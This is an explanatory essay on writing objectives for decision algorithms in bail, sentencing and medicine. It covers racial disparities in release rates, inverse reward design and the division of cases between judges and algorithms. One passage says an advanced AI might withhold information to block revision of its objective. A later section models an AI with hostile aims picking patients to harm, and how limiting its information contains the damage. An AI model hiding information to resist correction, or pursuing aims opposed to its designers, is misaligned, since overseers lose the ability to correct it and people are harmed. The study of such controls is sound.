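Respecting whatever aims people have can mean protecting a forbidden one. In 595,186 New York City cases examined by Arnold and colleagues, judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. That gap alone doesn't show unfair treatment, because the two groups may differ in their risk of missing court or being arrested again.

The researchers compare defendants who would behave the same way if released, rather than defendants with similar criminal records. If the police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who relies on arrest records will treat equally risky people differently, and a comparison that holds records fixed will hide that difference. The researchers call a remaining difference in release rates disparate impact, after a legal doctrine that looks at effects rather than intentions. In 1971, for example, the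 Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement shut out many Black workers and had little to do with job performance.

The method needs only the average risk for each race. The researchers estimate this much as Angelova and colleagues did, by extending the trend among lenient judges, and get 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

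Of every 100 white defendants, judges released 76.7, of whom 20.4 committed misconduct and 56.3 did not. If 34.6 of the 100 would commit misconduct when released, the other 65.4 would not. Judges therefore released 56.3/65.4, or about 86 percent, of the white defendants who would not have committed misconduct. The table gives the results for both races.

| Defendants | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap (percentage points) |
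|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| Those who would behave well if released | 86.1% | 82.3% | 3.8 |
| Those who would commit misconduct if released | 59.0% | 53.0% | 6.0 |

Averaging the last two gaps, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, gives about 4.7 points out of 7.2. Arnold and colleagues also adjust for the courtroom and shift, and get 4.2 points out of 6.8, or 62 percent. Differences in risk account for the rest.

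The 62 percent is the paper's most cautious estimate, and two other ways of extending the trend give 79 percent. For the disparity to disappear, the average risk of Black defendants would have to be 51.6 percent instead of 43.6. The results are similar if misconduct means only missed court dates or only new arrests, so judges' caring more about one than the other doesn't explain the gap.

Judges would have had to release about 2,609 more Black defendants a year to close the gap through releases alone. Deferring to judges would leave those people in jail, and some of the methods for detecting other aims might do the same. Rambachan's test can allow the risk cutoff to depend on race, in which case a judge with a lower cutoff for Black defendants can pass. A researcher who inferred values from that judge's choices would find a lower weight on Black defendants' freedom, and an AI built to respect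 that weight would continue the discrimination.

The disparity can have causes other than dislike. Arnold and colleagues find evidence that judges are racially biased, which in their model can mean either a preference or a false stereotype, and that judges also use accurate information about each group's average risk. Better predictions might correct a false stereotype, but they could also encourage judges to use race as a clue to risk, which is forbidden.

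The measurement also depends on which aims are legitimate. The researchers compare defendants with equal potential for misconduct because, in their view, bail's only legal objective is to prevent misconduct while releasing most defendants. If judges were also legally required to avoid detaining carers, the fair comparison would be between defendants with equal potential for misconduct and equal caring responsibilities.

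### Does a target displace an institution's purposes?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to a class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a score for accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but the score favors teenagers from wealthy neighborhoods, families can't plan ahead, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. The state wanted safer roads but never meant to give up fairness or predictability.

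Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan see the same danger in college admissions. An admissions committee may care about academic promise, character, hardship and what a student would add to campus life. A model that predicts grades needs a single target, so debate about the college's purpose narrows to debate about what to predict. A college could combine several aims into one target, but Barocas and colleagues think this quickly becomes unwieldy and rarely gets much debate.

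The choice of what to predict can also limit which remedies a court considers. Wang and colleagues point out that risk prediction lends itself to jailing defendants, while other ways of getting them to court go unexplored. A court that ranks defendants by risk may never consider whether some of them just need help getting there.

*Against Predictive Optimization* examines eight systems, including COMPAS and the Allegheny screening tool, and finds at least partial evidence of the same seven shortcomings in each. It concludes that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate," so developers and the institutions using them must justify them. Much of the evidence is partial or comes from similar systems, and the paper chose the eight for their serious consequences, so the findings support a demand for justification better than a verdict on any particular tool. The paper acknowledges that its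 argument is weaker for decision aids, because a person who treats the score as one factor among several can still pursue the institution's other purposes.

Defenders of decision aids answer that officials' aims are hidden when they decide without one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang's study of how housing authorities allocate assistance. The authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, though helping those households seems closer to the program's basic purpose. Officials may have had good reasons, but they rarely gave them. If they had needed to agree on an explicit target, other people could have seen and challenged their choice.

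An algorithm is also easier to test than a person. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that scores, such as a 0.73 where the threshold is 0.80, let people check exactly what would have changed the decision, which human judgment rarely allows. However, a lawyer can cross-examine an official about their reasons, which is not possible with an algorithm.

A health system used an algorithm that predicted patients' costs to choose who would get extra care. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, partly because they received less care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Because the algorithm had an explicit target, researchers could trace the error to it. But as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out, the health system may have wanted only to cut costs, in which case the target matched its goal and the problem was the goal itself.

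Auditing has limits too. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), on software for analyzing DNA evidence, warns that a badly designed audit can lend credibility to an inadequate system. Even a good audit of a bail algorithm might show only that the algorithm predicts missed court dates accurately. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) adds that choices about measurement can take policy questions out of democratic debate.

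The defenders are right that it is hard to hold people accountable for unstated aims, and the racial gap in New York's releases shows that disparities can persist when judges use their discretion. But a written objective reveals only the aims someone thought to include. A person who reads that an algorithm minimizes missed court dates can object to that goal, but won't learn that judges used to send some parents home to their children.

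## How should an AI's objective be written when people track more than is measured?

Suppose a legislature decides that bail courts should consider harm to defendants' children, but the courts' algorithm predicts only missed court dates. Its developers could change the objective to account for harm to children, or leave the prediction alone and let judges weigh that harm. They could also design the algorithm to treat its written objective as incomplete, use it in only some cases, or limit what it can do.

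### Adding the omitted outcomes

In the imaginary court with 25 jail places, the algorithm jailed 25 carers with a 32 percent risk of missing court instead of 25 other people with a 20 percent risk. If the court starts recording who is a carer, the developers can subtract *k*, the extra harm of jailing a carer, from the benefit of jailing that person. If *k* equals 0.20 of a missed appearance, the algorithm jails the 20 percent group instead.

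The developers could instead set a limit, such as no more than five carers in jail. The algorithm then jails five carers and 20 people from the 20 percent group, and we can expect 12.4 missed appearances rather than 10. With a limit, nobody has to name a value for *k*, but there is still a trade-off. The court accepts 2.4 more missed appearances to keep 20 carers out of jail, or 0.12 per carer.

Someone has to choose the weight or the limit. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest basing an algorithm's design on a model of what the decision maker is trying to achieve, but people's choices alone don't reveal their aims. Most criminal justice tools also turn predictions into recommendations using cutoffs, which depend on value judgments. The builders, a government agency, or both together may choose these cutoffs. Builders designed the most widely used tools for many jurisdictions, so these tools don't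 reflect any one place's priorities. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that policymakers could adjust them, because algorithms have "equity knobs" that people lack.

New York City's bail recommendations changed greatly when the city chose its own cutoffs. Its old tool, in use since 2003, recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants. For a new tool in November 2019, the city government set cutoffs using estimates of how many more people judges could release without increasing missed court dates. The new tool, which Ludwig and Mullainathan's research center helped build, recommended release for 83.9 percent of Black defendants and 83.5 percent of white defendants. Judges still released white defendants more often, by 3 percentage points. These figures don't show whether missed court dates stayed level.

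Every outcome added to the objective has its own measurement problems. Arrests for minor offenses depend heavily on police discretion, so an objective that includes them may penalize people from heavily policed neighborhoods. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest using more serious offenses, or convictions instead of arrests.

The objective also needs to reflect how much a decision changes an outcome, rather than how likely the outcome is. Ludwig and Mullainathan criticize allocating social programs by people's risk of crime rather than by how much the program would help them. A court could easily make the same mistake by considering only how likely a defendant's children are to enter foster care. Some children are likely to enter it whether or not the court jails their parent, so the court needs to know how much jailing the parent raises that probability.

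Other considerations aren't outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* analyzes objectives that score an outcome the same way however it came about. Such an objective can include a child's entry into foster care, but not whether a defendant deserves punishment, because that depends on what the defendant did.

### Should values enter during training or afterward?

When a court or hospital knows how bad each kind of error is, developers can penalize worse errors more heavily while training the model, or they can train the model to report accurate probabilities and then choose a cutoff that reflects how bad each error is. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right cutoff is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent.

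Developers often weight errors in training by how much they matter, so that the model learns from the objective people care about. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with neural networks that diagnose chest X-rays. In each test, they made one condition count 99 times as much as any other. They trained some models with these weights and others without them, then adjusted the second group's probabilities after training to reflect the same weights. The table shows averages over five training runs. The loss is a weighted penalty for inaccurate probabilities (lower is better), and the score is weighted credit for correct diagnoses (higher is better).

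| Condition given extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterward | Score, weights in training | Score, weights afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (dense patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

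After their probabilities were adjusted for the costs, the models trained without weights had a lower loss than the weighted models for all four conditions, even though the weighted models had been trained to reduce that loss. For pneumonia the difference was about 7 percent, and the worst of the five unweighted runs had a lower loss than the best of the five weighted ones. The score improved by about 6 percent for pneumonia but not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration, because better probabilities don't always change the diagnosis. Without the adjustment, the unweighted models did significantly worse than the weighted ones.

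A simple case with two possible diagnoses shows how weights can get in the way of learning. Let *q* be the true probability of pneumonia. A model trained without weights minimizes its loss by reporting *q*. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the best report is

99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*).

The reported probability is 92 percent for a patient whose actual probability is 10 percent, and 99 percent for a patient whose actual probability is 50 percent. Learning to tell these patients apart now hardly changes the report, so training barely rewards it. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments that follow the slope of the loss, and the weights make the loss nearly flat over much of the range. Autor and colleagues describe this as a conflict between choosing and learning, because the weights lead the model to the right choice given what it has learned but make training less effective at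 teaching it more. The slope is steeper for extreme probabilities, so they say weighting might help on tasks where early learning is very easy.

The economist Joshua Gans reaches a similar conclusion from theory in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Suppose a needless detention counts as 2 units of harm and a missed court date as 3, so the court should jail defendants whose risk of missing court is above 40 percent. A model trained without these harm values sorts 100 defendants into 50 with a 10 percent risk and 50 with a 50 percent risk. The court jails the second 50, which leads to 5 missed dates and 25 needless detentions, or 65 units of harm. Suppose a model trained with the harm values sorts people less well, into halves with risks of 25 and 35 percent. Nobody is above the cutoff, so the court releases everyone and 30 people miss court, which is 90 units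 of harm. Lowering the cutoff to jail the 35 percent half would raise the harm to 102.5 units.

Gans proves that training a model without values built in is at least as good as training with them for every decision based on the prediction, however the user weighs different errors. The proof assumes that building in values makes fine distinctions less rewarding to learn, which depends on how developers scale the weights. It also assumes that one of the two models is a less informative version of the other. The experiments by Autor and colleagues suggest that the problem occurs in practice, but they cover only two kinds of image classification.

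Keeping values separate also helps when a payoff is unrecorded. A judge who sees a 32 percent risk and knows that the defendant has a child can apply a higher cutoff, even if the developers have no data on children. However, the theorem doesn't automatically apply to a judge who knows more than the model. For it to apply, the model trained without values would have to be more informative within each kind of case the judge can distinguish, not just overall.

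The court can also change how it weighs its objectives without retraining the model. Training a chatbot on human preferences, by contrast, builds one set of weights into the chatbot. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for caution, and another scores the reverse. A chatbot trained with most of the weight on helpfulness will nearly always give the first, even to an organization that cares more about caution. Gans shows that if the weights may change and the training is intense enough, generating varied answers and selecting among them afterward works better. His comparison assumes that the selection always finds the best answer.

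Separating prediction from value judgments works only if people use the predicted probabilities well. Gans cites a study of radiologists, many of whom overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. He models this as a result of the effort that attention takes. Suppose detailed probabilities improve a judge's decisions by 10 units but take 5 units of effort to use, while a coarser signal with values built in improves them by 8 and takes 2. The coarser signal is better overall, with a net gain of 6 units rather than 5.

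Developers may be able to avoid this trade-off by training the model without values and then simplifying the output people see, for example into risk bands or a recommendation. But judges may follow a recommendation to protect themselves from blame, and Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that recommendations can mislead when many other factors matter to the judge.

### Treating the written objective as incomplete

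Lawyers have long worked with instructions that leave things out. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with AI objectives. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, because drafting is expensive, and because a court couldn't verify some conditions. Developers leave gaps in objectives for similar reasons. They may not think of defendants' children, may not want to pay for the data, or may have no workable way to measure a child's distress. The paper therefore calls errors in objectives "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

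People also leave some gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a third party to settle whatever the contract doesn't cover. In a court, the judge could be that third party. The judge's overrides would then be a planned way of completing the objective, and a court that counted every override as noncompliance would undermine its own design.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. A clerk told to reduce missed court dates knows not to do it by threatening defendants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could fill gaps in the same way. This would be hardest where law and public opinion disagree, as they do about bail in New York. Revising an AI's objective later may also be harder than renegotiating a contract, because an advanced system might withhold information to prevent the change.

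*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a mathematical way to treat a written objective as evidence of what its designer wants. In its example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass, tests it on grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. A robot that takes its objective literally may drive into lava. But in a world without lava, an objective that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior, so the engineer's choice of objective is no evidence that lava is harmless.

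The method starts from an assumption about how designers choose objectives:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*).

*V* is the value, under the true objective, of the behavior that the written objective produces in the setting the designer had in mind. A higher *β* means a more competent designer. Suppose one written objective would produce behavior worth 2 and another would produce behavior worth 1. A designer with a *β* of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to write the first, and a designer with a *β* of 3 is about 20 times as likely. The system then infers from the objective it was given what the designer's true objective might be. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible true objectives need not be ones the designer could have written down, so they can include concerns missing from the written version.

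Suppose developers wrote "minimize missed court dates" and tested the system in a court where no defendant had children. The system assigns a 50% chance that children don't count and a 50% chance that jailing a carer does extra harm equal to 0.20 missed appearances. In the court with 25 carers, its usual list does harm equal to 10 missed appearances if children don't count and 15 if they do, an average of 12.5. The judge's list does harm equal to 13 either way. A system that minimizes average harm still jails the carers, while one that minimizes worst-case harm spares them. To protect the children, the system therefore has to be cautious as well as uncertain about the objective. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to build in caution, such as planning for the worst case or comparing each option with a familiar baseline.

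Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world, where a robot using it avoided lava and did substantially better than one that took its objective literally. The method also worked when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree. The literal robot relied on one sensor and went to the wrong squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected.

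Bail is a harder case because carers have always been in the caseload, usually without anyone recording it, whereas lava was new to the robot. If developers test an objective on ordinary cases and keep it, the method treats this as evidence that they approve of the results, including for carers. But the developers may never have known that those defendants had children. The system must also recognize that a case is unusual, which it can't do if the difference isn't in its data. A system that plans for the worst case may also refuse useful actions just because they are unfamiliar.

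### Leaving some cases to people

A court could let the algorithm decide ordinary cases and have judges decide those where unmeasured values matter. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study how to design an algorithm for this arrangement. In their model, a person looks at a case and either decides it or hands it to the algorithm, without reviewing the algorithm's choice. They show that the most accurate algorithm may not lead to the best decisions when paired with a person.

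One example uses a table of 16 equally common situations, each with a correct answer. The person can see only a situation's row, and the algorithm can see only its column. The penalty for a wrong answer is the square of the error.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

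The person needs no help with row 3, where the answer is always 40, and hands the other three rows to the algorithm. An algorithm designed to be as accurate as possible on its own gives the average of each column, such as 10 in column 4, and the team's average penalty is 54.5. If the designers ignore row 3, the algorithm's answer in column 4 becomes 0, and the team's average penalty falls to 5.3. But a developer who tested the two algorithms without the person would wrongly pick the first, because its average penalty when deciding every case alone is 202, compared with 268 for the second.

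Row 3 could represent defendants who care for children. In the version where only five of the imaginary court's 25 riskiest defendants are carers, a judge could release those five and let the algorithm fill the jail from the defendants who aren't carers. The court would then jail no carers and keep most of the algorithm's gain in court appearances.

But designers can find the right division this way only if the penalty includes everything that matters. If the penalty includes only missed court dates, the algorithm appears to do better than the judge on defendants who care for children, so it is given their cases. The court therefore has to use other grounds to decide which cases the judge should keep. The judge also has to find out whether a defendant has a child before handing over the case.

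Even with a complete penalty, the best division of cases between people and the algorithm can be hard to find. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large version of it efficiently. They give efficient methods for some simpler versions, such as when the person or the algorithm sees only a few features. A practical approach is to watch which cases people hand over, retrain the algorithm on those, and repeat. This can miss the best division, but it often did quite well in simulations. A court that took this approach would have to keep its judges, because an algorithm trained to leave carers' cases to people could do very badly if a budget cut later meant it had to decide those cases too.

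### Limiting an AI whose aims are uncertain

The options so far assume that the algorithm will pursue the objective people give it. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how much to rely on an AI that may pursue a different one. They consider a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. The designer can fix how many patients in each group receive it and limit the information the AI uses to choose them.

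Suppose the treatment would help 40 of 90 patients and harm the other 50. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. The AI has unlimited information, and the designer lets it choose 40 patients to treat. An AI that shares the designer's aims picks the 40 who benefit, for a total of +40, while an AI with the opposite aims picks 40 who are harmed, for −40. Choosing a different number of patients doesn't improve this tradeoff. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's information is unlimited, the designer must accept a unit of possible loss for every unit of possible gain over what they could achieve without the AI.

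Limiting the AI's information can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the designer lets the AI choose 15 patients, and it can identify patients who are certain to benefit but cannot pick out any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. A well-aligned AI picks 15 who benefit, for +15. The worst a hostile AI can do is pick 5 who benefit and 10 who are harmed, for −5. The possible gain is three times the possible loss. For patients whom the treatment will probably harm, the designer should therefore allow information that identifies clear benefit and may restrict information that identifies clear harm. For patients whom it will probably help, the advice is reversed.

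Fudenberg and Liang also show which groups to hand over to the AI first. In their example, the treatment helps 44 percent of patients aged 18 to 39, 70 percent of those aged 40 to 75 and 10 percent of those over 75. Treatment is worthwhile when the chance of benefit is above 50 percent, and a cautious designer should rely on the AI only in groups close to that threshold, starting with the youngest group and adding the oldest last. Among patients over 75, no restriction on information can guarantee that more than 10 percent of those chosen will benefit, so a hostile AI can do a lot of harm.

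A court should be careful about applying this rule, because an omitted payoff such as harm to a child is more likely to change which decision is right when the arguments for and against jail are evenly balanced. The model also covers only AIs whose aims fully match the designer's or directly oppose them, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for later work. A bail algorithm whose objective includes court appearances but not harm to children is partially aligned. Limiting information can still help there, as it did in the imaginary court, where the coarse algorithm did less harm than the accurate one.

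*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers moderate misalignment. It proves that handing over every decision requires an AI whose values are almost exactly right. Handing over particular kinds of decisions can be reasonable with a less well-aligned AI, if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than people or can do things they can't.

### Applying the options to a sentencing aid

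A judge might have to sentence a 20-year-old who acted as lookout in a burglary, shows remorse and looks after a child. A sentencing aid scored on reoffending recommends prison, mostly because of the defendant's age. The judge may also want to weigh the defendant's circumstances, blame and remorse. The table shows which of these omitted considerations each option could protect.

| Option | What it could protect | What it would miss |
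|---|---|---|
| Add outcomes to the objective | The child's welfare and the defendant's future job | Remorse and degree of blame |
| Report a probability and leave the values to the judge | Anything the judge notices and the law allows | A child nobody mentions in court |
| Treat the written objective as incomplete | Concerns raised by kinds of cases that developers never tested | Youth and remorse, which were present in the test cases |
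| Leave some cases to judges | Concerns tied to a trait known in advance, such as age | Remorse that appears only at the hearing |
| Limit numbers or information | Young defendants as a group | The difference between a lookout and an organizer of the same age |

Developers could try to add remorse to the objective by having probation officers rate it. But if the rating shortened sentences, every defendant would have a reason to act remorseful, and the rating would soon become a worse measure of sincerity. Blame is easier to record, at least in part, because a case file can show who planned a burglary. But no later outcome shows how much less punishment a lookout deserves, so someone would have to set the weight of blame in the objective directly.

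Reporting a probability is therefore the best starting point for sentencing, where many relevant considerations are unrecorded or aren't outcomes. The aid should also show which factors contributed most to the risk, as Stevenson and Slobogin recommend, so that the judge can see how much age contributed. But this option also gives judges the most room to act on prejudice or protect themselves. A judge could treat a 40 percent risk as acceptable for white defendants and too high for Black defendants, so the court would still need to compare how judges treat people with similar risks.

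Adding a limit to the AI's objective would be useful where a group has a lot to lose. In Virginia, strictly following the risk score would have sent many more young defendants to jail or prison. The state could have prevented this by capping the share of young defendants it locked up, without first settling whether judges had spared them out of mercy or by mistake. Judges would still have to decide which young defendants to spare.
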